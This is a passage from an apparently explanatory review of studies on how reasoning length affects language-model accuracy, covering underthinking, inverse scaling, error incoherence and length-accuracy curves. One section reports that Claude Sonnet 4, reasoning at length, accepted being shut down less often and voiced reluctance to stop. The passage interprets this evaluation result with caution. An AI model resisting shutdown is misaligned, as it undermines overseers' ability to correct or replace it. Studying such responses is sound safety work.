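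This is a better test of a thought than the one by Wang and colleagues, because the model that wrote the thought has to finish it without seeing the answer. Between 11.6% and 13.8% of the thoughts passed and became training pairs, though the method also dropped examples that were too long. But the test doesn't show that the thought helped, because the model might have solved the problem from the question alone. A comparison with continuations that start without any thought would have shown whether it did.

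The training examples came only from olympiad mathematics. The table gives averages over the four test sets that Peng and colleagues also used for the penalty.

| Model | Change in tokens | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model trained on R1's output | −30.0% | +1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | −34.5% | +4.0 |
| 14B model trained on R1's output | −19.3% | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | −20.4% | +2.9 |

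The token savings are large and consistent, and they also appeared on programming, medical and common-sense questions. The accuracy gains are less certain. Most of the gain for Qwen3-8B comes from the programming set, where the original model scored 71.8% and the trained one 83.2%. On the other three sets, the average gain was about 1.5 points. Three other methods that left the model's reasoning switched on also scored between 80% and 84% on the programming set. One of these was the switching penalty, which barely changed the length of the answers, so the original model's score may have been unusually low.

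A limit on answer length may also have helped the trained models. Peng and colleagues capped every answer at 14,336 tokens. The original Qwen3-8B averaged 10,895 tokens on AIME 2024, so some of its chains probably hit the limit before reaching an answer. After training, the average was 7,640. A model that writes less will hit the limit less often, even if it is no better at choosing an approach.

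Training a model to persist could also make it follow bad ideas to the end. Peng and colleagues checked this by collecting problems on which the original model's first thought was wrong and making the model continue from that thought. The trained models could still leave a bad idea. After training, accuracy rose from 13.2% to 20.3% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 23.5% to 26.6% for Qwen3-8B, and both models wrote shorter continuations.

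### Puzzles that a program can check

All of these methods have to estimate whether an abandoned idea was any good, but on some puzzles a program can work it out. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles about who lives in which house, the 24 Game (combining four numbers to make 24), and planning problems such as restacking blocks. A language model labelled each step of a reasoning chain, and a program arranged the steps into a tree of intermediate results. Whenever the reasoning model left a branch, the program used the rules of the puzzle to determine whether that branch could still lead to a solution.

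The main analysis covered 11,718 chains by Qwen3-8B. In 47% of them, the model abandoned at least one hypothesis that could still have succeeded. Premature abandonment was common, at least on these puzzles, but it had almost no relation to whether the answer was right. Li and colleagues compared chains of equal length on the same kind of puzzle. Those with premature abandonment had 1.07 times the odds of a wrong answer, and the margin of error (0.95 to 1.20) includes 1, which would mean no difference. By comparison, chains in which the model derived something that didn't follow from its earlier results had 2.9 times the odds of a wrong answer.

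The models often returned to branches they had abandoned, which limited the harm. They went back to 71% of abandoned branches in the 24 Game, 43% in the logic puzzles and 22% in the planning problems. Abandonment was associated with more wrong answers only in the planning problems, where the models returned least often. The main harm was lost time, with the median detour taking up about a fifth of the chain before the model returned or the chain ended.

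Half of the switches that came with a word such as "alternatively" left a branch that could no longer succeed. Penalizing those words would therefore suppress useful switches about as often as harmful ones, which may explain why the switching penalty helped so little.

Four language-model researchers reviewed a sample of the steps that the program had flagged as abandonments and confirmed only 32% of them. The text rarely makes clear whether a branch was still viable, so the reviewers may have been wrong about some steps. But if many flags are wrong, the errors would make a real link between abandonment and wrong answers look weaker, and the true odds ratio could be further from 1.

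There is also evidence that models fail by staying with bad ideas for too long. In Li and colleagues' experiments, some chains ran out of tokens on puzzles that the same model finished on other attempts. The median unfinished chain spent about twice as many tokens on dead ends as the finished ones. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) deleted failed attempts from chains and had the model continue from the edited text. Accuracy rose, which suggests that a failed attempt influences later reasoning even after the model has moved on. If so, some chains would benefit from switching earlier, which is the opposite of what the penalty encourages.

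### Newer and larger models

The evidence on newer models is limited. Peng and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B, released in 2025, often reached a correct thought early on AIME 2024 problems but then kept switching to other thoughts. Li and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters on the same puzzles and found that larger models did not abandon viable branches less often. Larger models made fewer steps that didn't follow from earlier ones, at least up to 8 billion parameters.

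None of the four papers that measure switching tested a leading model from 2026. Peng and colleagues used a more recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but only to judge other models' thoughts. The Qwen3 results show that the habit persisted through one generation of open models, but not whether it persists in systems with much more training.

### Too few tokens, or too many ideas

Su and colleagues use "underthinking" to mean only writing too few tokens. In that sense it is the opposite of overthinking, and the same chain of thought can't show both.

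A long chain of thought can still be underthinking, in the sense that Wang and colleagues use. QwQ's answer to the ellipse problem ran to 7,681 tokens, but it was split across 25 thoughts that averaged about 300 tokens, and the model worked out none of its ideas fully.

The puzzles that Li and colleagues studied include clearer cases. In 17.7% of the chains that failed, the model wrote down a complete correct solution but then lost it or ran out of tokens. This is overthinking, because the model already had the answer. In about a third of these chains, the model also abandoned a branch that could still succeed, either at that point or later, so the same chain showed both overthinking and underthinking.

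Other uses of "underthinking" fall between the two senses. Some models write "I give up" partway through a puzzle and then answer wrongly, which Wang and colleagues count as underthinking. Such a chain stopped too soon, and it may also have abandoned a good idea. Zhang, Wu and colleagues measure underthinking by counting thoughts shorter than 100 tokens. This doesn't test whether the thoughts were promising, so a model that quickly and rightly rejects ten bad ideas gets a worse score than one that pursues a single bad idea at length.

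The length of a chain doesn't indicate what would have improved it. If QwQ had stopped at token 411 on the ellipse problem, it would have had a sound first step and no answer. With more tokens at the end, it would probably have started a twenty-sixth approach. The extra tokens would have been useful right after the first thought, when it still had to turn its observation about the ellipses into a solution.

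## On which tasks does longer reasoning make answers worse?

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. They released their study in July 2025, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it that December. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, or in its fellowship programme.

The nine models tested were Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 from Anthropic; o3-mini, o4-mini and o3 from OpenAI; and three open models, Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and a compressed copy of DeepSeek-R1.

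### How the study varied the length

In the "controlled" set-up, the team stated a token budget of up to 16,384 tokens in the prompt, told the model in capital letters that it had to use all of them, and added a phrase such as "think harder". For OpenAI's models, they used the low, medium and high effort settings. For the shortest condition, they turned reasoning off in the Claude models and gave the open models an empty chain of thought, but OpenAI's models had no such option. Every model answered every question at every budget, so the questions were no harder at the longer budgets than at the shorter ones.

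In the "natural" set-up, the team asked for step-by-step analysis without mentioning length, then compared the shorter and longer of five answers to each question.

### Counting with distractors

The simplest task was to count two things. In one prompt, you have an apple and an orange, a friend gives you a riddle that there is a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious apple and a Navel orange, and the question is how many fruits you have. The team generated 2,500 such questions, each with one to five irrelevant statements, and the answer was always 2.

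Opus 4 answered nearly all of these correctly without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% in both set-ups as its chains grew. R1 declined only in the natural set-up, where its accuracy on questions with five distractors fell from 70% for its shortest chains to 30% for its longest. OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 stayed close to 100%, and Gema and colleagues note that o3 also wrote shorter chains on this task than Opus 4 or R1.

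Opus 4 made one of its errors on a question about a board game and a video game. The question included four distractors: a 13% probability that the games were imported, a 61% probability about who had given them, an upper limit of 38 games, and a friend's opinion that the total was divisible by 2. With reasoning turned off, Opus 4 wrote a few lines of working in its reply and answered 2. With the largest reasoning budget, it reached 2 more than once but kept returning to the percentages, and it took the word "calculate" as a hint that the problem was harder than counting. It finally multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26, which fits both the upper limit and the friend's opinion.

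Gema and colleagues found the same pattern in other reasoning chains. The models tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, which is sensible on most exam questions, and longer chains gave them more opportunities to do so.

In a second version of the task, the distractors were snippets of Python code. Opus 4 fell from near-perfect accuracy to about 80% in the controlled set-up. OpenAI's models improved with more reasoning but still scored lower than Opus 4 did after its decline. A model whose accuracy falls with longer reasoning can therefore still be the better choice.

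When the distractors were statements about AI alignment, cognitive biases or the philosophy of perception, accuracy stayed nearly perfect at every length, and the largest drop was about two points. The models could ignore irrelevant text if it didn't look like material for a calculation.

### Trivial questions that look like famous puzzles

Gema and colleagues suspected that the models were matching questions to well-known problems, so they wrote 812 trivial questions that resembled famous paradoxes. One is based on the birthday paradox, which is that in a group of only 23 people there is about an even chance that two share a birthday. The model is told that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and is then asked how many rooms there are. The answer is 1.

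Opus 4 and R1 became less accurate with longer reasoning in both set-ups. Their answers typically began by comparing the problem to the paradox, then applied the solution to the real paradox.

In the controlled set-up, o3 did better when the question contained more distractors. Gema and colleagues explain that the extra text made the paradox harder to recognize, so o3 dealt with the actual question. This fits the results, but the team could not check it against o3's chains of thought, which OpenAI hides.

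### Predicting grades

The third task was to predict a student's grade, between 0 and 10, from their stress level and their hours of study, sleep, exercise and social life, using a public dataset. The team tested the model on 500 students and measured the typical size of its errors (the root mean square error).

Study time was the best predictor of actual grades, with a correlation of 0.73. Without reasoning, Opus 4's predictions largely followed study time. As its reasoning got longer, the model relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which predict grades poorly in this dataset.

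For example, one student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and spent 9 on physical activity. The student's grade was 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with a budget of 16,384. The predictions got worse because the model argued in its longer chains that so much exercise and so little sleep would exhaust the student, which would be a reasonable worry about a real person.

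Only some models showed this decline. In the controlled set-up, Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini and R1 became less accurate with longer reasoning, Qwen3-32B became more accurate, and the other four showed no clear trend. In the natural set-up, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly declined.

Adding eight or sixteen other students with their grades to the prompt as worked examples largely solved the problem. Every model made smaller errors, and reasoning length stopped mattering for all except o3-mini. The models now searched for the most similar student in their reasoning and started from that student's grade.

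However, the examples have to resemble the test student. In a variant of the dataset, the team divided the students into groups in which more study went with lower grades, although the relationship across all students was positive. Errors were about 0.2 points when the examples came from the test student's group and 1.2 to 1.5 points when they came from a different group. Longer reasoning did not reduce the larger errors, even at 20,000 tokens.

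### Zebra puzzles

A zebra puzzle describes a row of people who differ in features such as hobby, sport and favourite flower, and gives clues such as "the squash player is immediately to the left of the person who likes fishing". The solver must work out, for example, where the supporter of a certain football team is standing. Gema and colleagues used 200 of these puzzles from the benchmark BIG-Bench Extra Hard, with grids from five by five to eight by eight. They estimated that even the largest puzzles needed only about 6,400 tokens if the model made no wrong turns, and the models had 16,000 available.

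The two set-ups gave very different results. When the models chose their own length, accuracy fell from the shortest chains to the longest in all nine. When the prompt set the budget, none of the nine showed a clear overall decline. Three Claude models and o3-mini became more accurate with larger budgets, and the other five had no clear trend. (For Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, the rise was uneven, with a dip at middle lengths.)

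Gema and colleagues compared the shortest and longest chains from the natural set-up. In the shortest, the model worked through the clues in order, whereas in the longest it tested one arrangement after another and doubted deductions it had already made. They suggest that an explicit budget may keep a model from exploring so aimlessly. But an early mistake may have made some of the chains longer.

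### How common were the declines?

The table shows how many of the nine models became less accurate, more accurate, or neither as reasoning grew longer. "Neither" includes flat trends and trends too noisy to classify.

| Task | Controlled: worse | Controlled: better | Controlled: neither | Natural: worse | Natural: better | Natural: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, numerical distractors | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
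| Counting, code distractors | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Grades, no examples | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Grades, with examples | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Zebra puzzles | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 23 | 21 | 0 | 24 |

In the controlled set-up, declines were no more common than improvements, even though the team had designed most of the tasks to produce declines. In the natural set-up, nearly half of the combinations declined and none improved. The team tested thousands of answers and could detect a drop of a few points, so some of those declines are small. For example, o4-mini counts as declining on the first task, but its accuracy stayed above 92%.

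Claude models account for eight of the eleven controlled declines. OpenAI's models declined only on the grades task, and only o3-mini did so clearly. This difference suggests that the effect depends on how a model was trained as well as on the task.

Gema and colleagues found no decline in accuracy with longer reasoning when they gave Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 four sets of school arithmetic problems. One set, GSM-IC, adds irrelevant sentences to GSM8K problems, much like the counting task. But the models' reasoning stayed under 1,000 tokens on all four sets, even when the prompt asked for far more, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of much longer reasoning on such problems.

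The team also tried the nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. One task redefines a familiar symbol, for example by setting π to 462, and tests whether the model uses the new value. With longer reasoning, accuracy on these tasks mostly stayed the same or rose. The main exception was a task in which the model has to avoid completing a well-known phrase from memory. Sonnet 4's accuracy on it dropped when the team turned reasoning on, but did not fall further as the reasoning got longer.

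### Questions about being shut down

Gema and colleagues also tested whether longer reasoning changes how models answer AI safety questions. They used fifteen sets of multiple-choice questions from a 2023 collection by Perez and colleagues at Anthropic. The sets cover topics such as seeking power, accepting changes to one's objectives and preferring immediate rewards. For each set, they measured how often a model chose the answer that safety researchers would want.

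The clearest trend was in a set of 953 questions about survival. One question is whether the model is okay with its developers' decision to unplug it after building a better assistant. Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off in 60% of its answers without extended reasoning, but in only 47% at the longest reasoning budget. For o3, the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for R1 it stayed at about 71–72%.

In its explanations, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation when it answered without reasoning. With a large reasoning budget, it often described a reluctance to stop interacting with people, although it questioned whether this reluctance was real or simulated.

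Most of the other results were flat or noisy. Several models gave a smaller share of desired answers to questions about accepting changes to their objectives once reasoning was on, but that share then levelled off. On the questions about immediate rewards, o3-mini's answers got worse with longer reasoning. The study covered 135 combinations of model and question set, so a few declines would be unsurprising, but a drop of 13 points over 953 questions is too large to be sampling noise.

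The meaning of the drop is less clear. The survival question offers only two answers, "I am okay with that" and "I am not okay with that", with no option for uncertainty. In one of Sonnet 4's long chains, the model was unsure whether it had feelings and chose the second answer because it seemed to convey that complexity better. Some of the shift may therefore come from more hedged answers rather than a stronger preference for survival. The prompt also required the model to use its whole budget, and a model that must write thousands of tokens about its feelings will probably describe more elaborate ones.

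A multiple-choice answer also doesn't show what a model would do if it could prevent a shutdown. Researchers would have to test that by putting the model in a situation where it can act. Still, the result shows that a model's answers to a safety test can depend on how long it reasons, and Gema and colleagues recommend running such tests across the full range of reasoning lengths.

### Objections to the study

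One objection is that Gema and colleagues wrote most of the tasks in order to find declines, so the results can't show how often longer reasoning does harm in ordinary use. The grades and the zebra puzzles, however, came from existing datasets. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are mostly synthetic, but argue that real prompts also contain irrelevant material, such as loosely related documents from a search tool or too much context pasted in by a user. Irrelevant material is not enough by itself to cause a decline, though, since neither the irrelevant sentences in GSM-IC nor the philosophical distractors caused one.

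Claude models became less accurate on the counting task with longer reasoning even in the natural set-up, where the prompt does not tell them to use a set number of tokens. That instruction therefore cannot be the only cause of the decline, though it could encourage overthinking, since a model that has counted two fruits after fifty tokens can fill 16,384 only by looking for complications. A third, "cautioned" set-up stated a budget but added that the model did not need to use all of it. All three Claude models again became less accurate on the counting task with numerical distractors, but Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 lost less accuracy on the grades task, and Opus 4 lost less on the counting task with code.

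A reader of the summary that Gema and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong raised another problem, that confusion about a question may cause a model both to write more and to answer wrongly. This objection applies to the natural set-up, but the reader directed it at the controlled one. There the team compared averages for each requested budget, and a model's confusion can't affect which budget the prompt requests.

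The evidence is therefore strongest when the set-ups agree. Claude models became less accurate on the counting task whether the prompt required long reasoning, permitted it or left the length open. The zebra puzzles are much weaker evidence that longer reasoning does harm, because all nine models became less accurate only when they chose the length themselves.

### Evidence from later models

All nine models date from 2025, and there appears to be no published rerun of the same tasks on 2026 models. Several 2026 papers test newer models on other tasks, but most only compare each model with and without reasoning, so these test whether reasoning hurts accuracy but not whether accuracy keeps falling as reasoning gets longer.

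*SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters, such as finding the longest string in a list. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 out of 1 without thinking and lower with it, while Gemma4-31B scored about the same in both modes. The paper attributes the lower score to variation in how the model formats its answers after a long chain of thought, which matters most on tasks where the model already scores close to perfect.

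*BrainBench* (2026) tests common sense. Extended thinking helped on questions about what a speaker means, where the literal reading is often wrong. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics and on sentences with misleading wording. In these cases, the model sometimes started with the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one.

The declines were more consistent in *StemBind* (2026), which compares ten pairs of direct and thinking models on abstract visual puzzles. Thinking improved one of three scores in nine of the ten pairs, but lowered the other two in all ten. The thinking models used 10 to 25 times as many tokens. At most 5.4% of any model's chains reached the token limit, so the cap doesn't explain the lower scores.

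On theory-of-mind tasks, which ask what a character in a story knows or believes, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that long reasoning was associated with wrong answers and that limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem. Because the researchers imposed the limit, the gain can't be explained by confused reasoning tending to run longer.

Reasoning also failed to fix some weaknesses. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how strongly unreliable sources with plausible-looking methods influenced models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-32B were all susceptible with thinking on or off. Thinking made the effect slightly larger in Sonnet and Opus and slightly smaller in Haiku.

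Opus 4, whose accuracy on the fruit question fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%, did better with thinking on the Law School Admission Test. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that it answered 90.9% of 77 questions correctly with thinking turned off and 98.7% with it on. Thinking corrected six answers and introduced no new errors. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, the gain was 2.5 percentage points, almost entirely from the logical reasoning questions. Thinking made practically no difference on reading comprehension.

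Reasoning can thus improve a model's answers on one task and worsen the same model's answers on another. The LSAT questions are hard enough that a first answer may be wrong, and most of the information in them matters, whereas the first answer to the counting questions is nearly always right, and most of the information in them is meant to mislead.

### Tasks on which deliberation also hurts people

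A list of known failures doesn't tell a user which other tasks are at risk. An earlier paper, *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024), tried to predict them from psychology. It tested models with and without a chain of thought on versions of six kinds of task that people do worse on when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words. Most of the models were ordinary chat models that wrote a chain of thought because the prompt asked for one. The exception was o1-preview, an early release of OpenAI's first reasoning model.

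Chains of thought hurt most models on three of the six tasks:

- **Artificial grammar.** The model sees 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules and judges whether a new string follows them too. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% with a chain of thought, where guessing would give 50%. On a subset of 440 problems, o1-preview scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o scored 94% without a chain.
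- **Face recognition.** The model sees a face and then picks the same person from five pictures of people who all fit the same description. All six models did worse with a chain of thought, though for one of them the drop was within the margin of error. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64% to 51.2%.
- **Categories with exceptions.** The model learns to sort ten vehicles into two groups by going through the list repeatedly and receiving feedback. One feature predicts the group for eight of the ten, while the licence plate identifies each vehicle exactly. GPT-4o needed 2.9 rounds on average to learn the list when it answered directly, and 12.5 with a chain of thought.

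In the last task, GPT-4o's accuracy with a chain of thought stayed at about eight out of ten, which is what the imperfect rule would give. It kept looking for a general rule when it only had to remember the feedback. When the researchers strongly prompted it to match licence plates, the chain of thought did no harm. The search for a general rule resembles Opus 4's errors on the grades, where longer reasoning replaced a simple, accurate approach with a more interesting explanation.

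The other three tasks gave mixed results. People become worse at spotting a contradiction after trying to explain how both statements could be true, but GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of such problems rose from 53.2% to 93.9% with a chain of thought. On a task about tilting glasses of water, where people do better if they imagine the movement, reasoning made no significant difference to any model. When choosing the best of four apartments from a long list of features, most models did as well or better with a chain of thought, probably because they could refer back to the list, whereas people have to remember it.

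To check whether psychology had helped them find tasks where reasoning hurts models, Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 earlier results, each measuring the difference between answers with and without a chain of thought. They drew 50 of the earlier results at random 100,000 times, and no draw had as large an average drop in performance as their own set. Human experience is therefore a useful guide to where reasoning may hurt a model, though it was wrong for half of the tasks.

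The comparison between o1-preview and GPT-4o is weaker evidence than the rest because the two models differ in their training and OpenAI offered no way to turn off o1-preview's reasoning. GPT-4o's own drop on the full set of grammar problems is a fairer measure, but the effect on those problems varied a great deal between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.9% without a chain of thought and 67.7% with one.

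*The Curse of CoT* (2025) offers an explanation for results like those on the grammar task. It studied problems in which a model must infer a pattern from examples in the prompt. Models were poor at stating the pattern in words, and a wrong statement in the chain of thought interfered with answers they could often get right when answering directly. If this explanation is right, reasoning should do the most harm on tasks where a model can recognize a pattern more reliably than it can describe it.

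Overriding a first impression can also be useful. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) follows up on work by Liu and colleagues, examining whether reasoning also weakens the social stereotypes that models pick up from their training text. Reasoning reduced measured bias, but only in some cases.

### Do errors become less consistent?

Accuracy alone doesn't reveal whether a model makes the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent errors are. They split a model's error into two parts. Bias is the part that recurs on every attempt, and variance is the part that changes between attempts:

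error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

The totals cover all the questions in a test. Suppose a model writes the same program ten times, and six versions pass a check. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the target is 1 and the model's average is 0.6. The error, the average squared distance from the target, is 0.4. Bias² is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, and variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Error-incoherence is 0.24/0.4, or 0.6. A model that fails the check all ten times has no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.

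The team used this kind of calculation for SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, and a probability-based version for multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge. They tested Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question.

Error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning. Those questions are also harder, so the team then compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median chain length. The attempts with longer chains had substantially higher error-incoherence but almost the same accuracy.

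This finding differs from inverse scaling. If two sets of answers contain equally many errors, the set with higher error-incoherence has its errors spread across more questions, and fewer of them are mistakes the model makes every time. Repeating the question and combining the answers should correct more of them. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell roughly in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. This remedy isn't available when a model takes actions it cannot undo.

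Raising the reasoning budget had the opposite effect from natural variation in length. It made the models more accurate and slightly reduced error-incoherence for all of them except Sonnet 4. In the zebra puzzles, too, models did worse when they reasoned longer on their own but often did better when the prompt gave them a larger budget. In both studies, a chain that is unusually long for its question is a warning sign, but asking for more reasoning is not necessarily harmful.

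Hägele and colleagues describe one question about disconnection to which Sonnet 4 gave a different response on nearly every attempt. Its drop from 60% to 47% on the shutdown questions may therefore reflect answers that vary widely between attempts rather than a settled wish to survive.

Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their experiments support this only indirectly, since most of the errors they measured were wrong answers and failed software tests, and they did not investigate what causes the inconsistency. Error-incoherence is also only the share of total error that comes from inconsistency, so it can rise while a model makes fewer errors, both consistent and inconsistent.

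They would expect the opposite if developers rewarded the wrong thing in training. A more capable model would then pursue it more reliably, and consistent errors would come to dominate. On their tasks, the correct answer was clear, and they believe that the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing.

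## Does accuracy fall with length on ordinary benchmarks?

Standard tests of mathematics and science aren't designed to mislead a model, unlike most of the tasks that Gema and colleagues used. Several other studies have looked for a decline on these tests, and most report that accuracy rises with reasoning length, peaks and then falls. The size of the fall depends heavily on how the researchers varied the length.

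### Comparing chains for the same question

R1's chains for a single problem vary widely in length even when nobody asks for a particular length. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) had R1 write 50 chains for each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, sorted each problem's chains into five groups by length, and calculated each group's accuracy. On a number of problems, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. The average across problems followed the same curve after they rescaled the lengths so that each problem's shortest chain counted as 0 and its longest as 1. Each group held only ten chains on average, so the curve for any one problem is unreliable, but the combined curve uses 1,500 chains.

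They repeated the experiment with multiplication, where they could set the difficulty exactly. R1 always multiplied numbers of up to six digits correctly, however long it reasoned, and it almost always failed on numbers of more than twelve digits. Accuracy rose and then dropped considerably as reasoning got longer only for numbers of seven to eleven digits. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning length matters mainly on questions that a model gets right only some of the time.

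Marjanović and colleagues suggest two reasons why very long chains fail. R1 may start on a wrong approach and keep trying until it gives up, or it may reach the right answer, wrongly reject it while checking, and settle on a different one. Stopping earlier would help only in the second case.

They also warn against treating the result as evidence against test-time compute. A hard problem may need a long chain, and they found only that each problem has its own best range of lengths. After submitting the paper to a journal, they added a preliminary test of Qwen3 and gpt-oss on mathematics. Qwen3 reasoned much like R1, while gpt-oss reasoned very differently, but all three models appeared to have a best range.

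Su and colleagues tested two models with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH, ranking ten responses to each question by length. Accuracy peaked near the short end. It was highest for the shortest responses in one of the four combinations of model and benchmark, for the second-shortest in two, and for the fourth-shortest in the other. The shortest response was correct on more than 60% of the questions.

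Part of the drop in accuracy at the greatest lengths may come from the limit of 8,000 tokens per response. Many of the longest samples on MATH probably reached that limit before stating a final answer.

In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by leaving out chains that had not finished within 32,768 tokens. They tested larger models, drew 20 chains for each question, and compared the shortest, the longest, and one picked at random. The table gives averages over three sets of 30 competition problems: AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the February 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament.

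| Model | Accuracy, shortest | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, longest | Tokens, shortest | Tokens, random | Tokens, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron, 49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% | 7,083 | 12,270 | 19,098 |
| 32B model trained on R1's output | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% | 5,791 | 11,218 | 19,233 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% | 10,109 | 14,685 | 21,867 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% | 12,750 | 18,954 | 24,615 |

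The shortest chain scored 2.2 to 15.7 points higher than a random one, and the longest scored 12 to 19 points lower. The score for the shortest chain uses a single answer to each of 90 problems, so each problem counts for 1.1 points. QwQ's gain is therefore about two problems, while the gain for Llama-Nemotron, a reasoning model that Nvidia built from Llama-3.3-70B, is about fourteen.

The advantage of using the shortest chain was smaller on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, where three of the models gained 1 to 4 points and R1 lost 0.4.

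The accuracy advantage of shorter chains also holds only among chains for the same question. When Hassid and colleagues split the mathematics problems into thirds by success rate, the models used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on the hardest third as on the easiest. On the hardest third of GPQA, correct chains weren't shorter than incorrect ones. QwQ, for example, averaged about 11,100 tokens when it was right and 10,600 when it was wrong.

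In all three studies the models chose their own lengths, so a chain may have run long because the model was already in difficulty.

### Forcing the model to continue

*Does Thinking More always Help?* varied the length of models' reasoning by replacing the marker that ends the chain with "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop. The study repeated this until the chains averaged about 16,000 tokens. It tested three models of 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, all trained on R1's output, on GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME 2024.

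Without intervention, the smallest model solved 82.2% of the GSM8K problems with an average of 385 tokens. It solved 87.3% with 1,100 tokens and 70.3% with 15,980. On MATH500, it solved 83.2% without intervention. Lengthening its chains of thought from 2,657 to 4,983 tokens raised its accuracy by about 1.5 points, but at 16,109 tokens its accuracy was 78.3%. The accuracy of the other two models also rose and then fell with length.

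The fall in accuracy is large, but at 15,980 tokens the chain for a school arithmetic problem is more than forty times as long as the model would have made it, and most of the "Wait"s come long after the model has finished solving the problem. The model's own chains on GSM8K were shorter than the best length, so on this evidence it stopped slightly too early. The experiment shows that forcing a model to continue for long enough can reduce its accuracy, but not that models continue past the best length on their own.

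Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, used the same technique on two models with 32 billion parameters. They set budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens, added "Wait" if a model tried to finish early, and forced an answer when the budget ran out. On 60 AIME problems, a model trained on R1's output scored 28.2% at 500 tokens, 46.5% at 4,000, 53.8% at 8,000, 55.8% at 12,000 and 54.9% at 16,000. The other model, s1-32B, also peaked at 12,000 tokens, then lost 1.8 points. The best budget rose with difficulty, from 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems in MATH500 to 7,500 for the hardest.

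Accuracy rises much more than it falls in these figures. A drop of 0.9 points on 60 problems is about half a problem, which is too small to establish a decline.

The paper's main evidence of harm is a count of how often an answer changed as the budget grew, but the count contradicts the accuracy figures. From 12,000 tokens onwards, the paper reports 24 changes from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong. On 60 problems, that would be a net loss of 55 correct answers, yet accuracy fell by less than one point. Unless the counts cover more answers than the paper describes, they can't support its conclusion that harmful changes outnumber helpful ones from about 7,000 tokens.

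Averages over a benchmark can also hide declines. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) notes that AIME problems vary in difficulty, so no single length is best for all of them. If accuracy peaks early on easy problems and late on hard ones, losses on the easy problems will cancel some of the gains on the hard ones, and the combined curve will look flatter than the curve for any one problem. *Critical Thinking* (2025) looked for a peak on ten tasks that require explicit logic or tracking a changing state, and found one across a variety of models.

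### Is the early gain an illusion?

*Does Thinking More always Help?* argues that even the initial gain from adding "Wait" is largely an illusion, because each addition makes the model's answers more varied, and variety alone can raise the average score.

A darts player who always throws slightly left of the bullseye will hit it a few times by accident if her hand begins to shake, and her score will rise although her aim is no better. If her hand shakes much harder, the darts will scatter over the wall and her score will fall again.

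The paper's mathematical version treats answers as points on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with spread s, centred at a distance d from the best answer. The reward is another bell curve, with spread r, centred on the best answer. The average reward is then:

average reward = 1 / √(2π(r² + s²)) × exp(−d² / (2(r² + s²)))

When r = 1 and d = 3, the average reward is 0.010 at s = 0.5, rises to 0.081 at s = 2.8, and falls to 0.038 at s = 10. It peaks where r² + s² = d². If d = 0, the model's outputs are already centered on the right place, and any extra spread lowers the average reward.

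To test whether adding "Wait" makes answers more varied, the researchers sampled several final answers after each addition and measured their entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they vary more. For the smallest model on GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 at 385 tokens to 2.79 at 6,136. On MATH500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved, then to 3.0 while accuracy fell.

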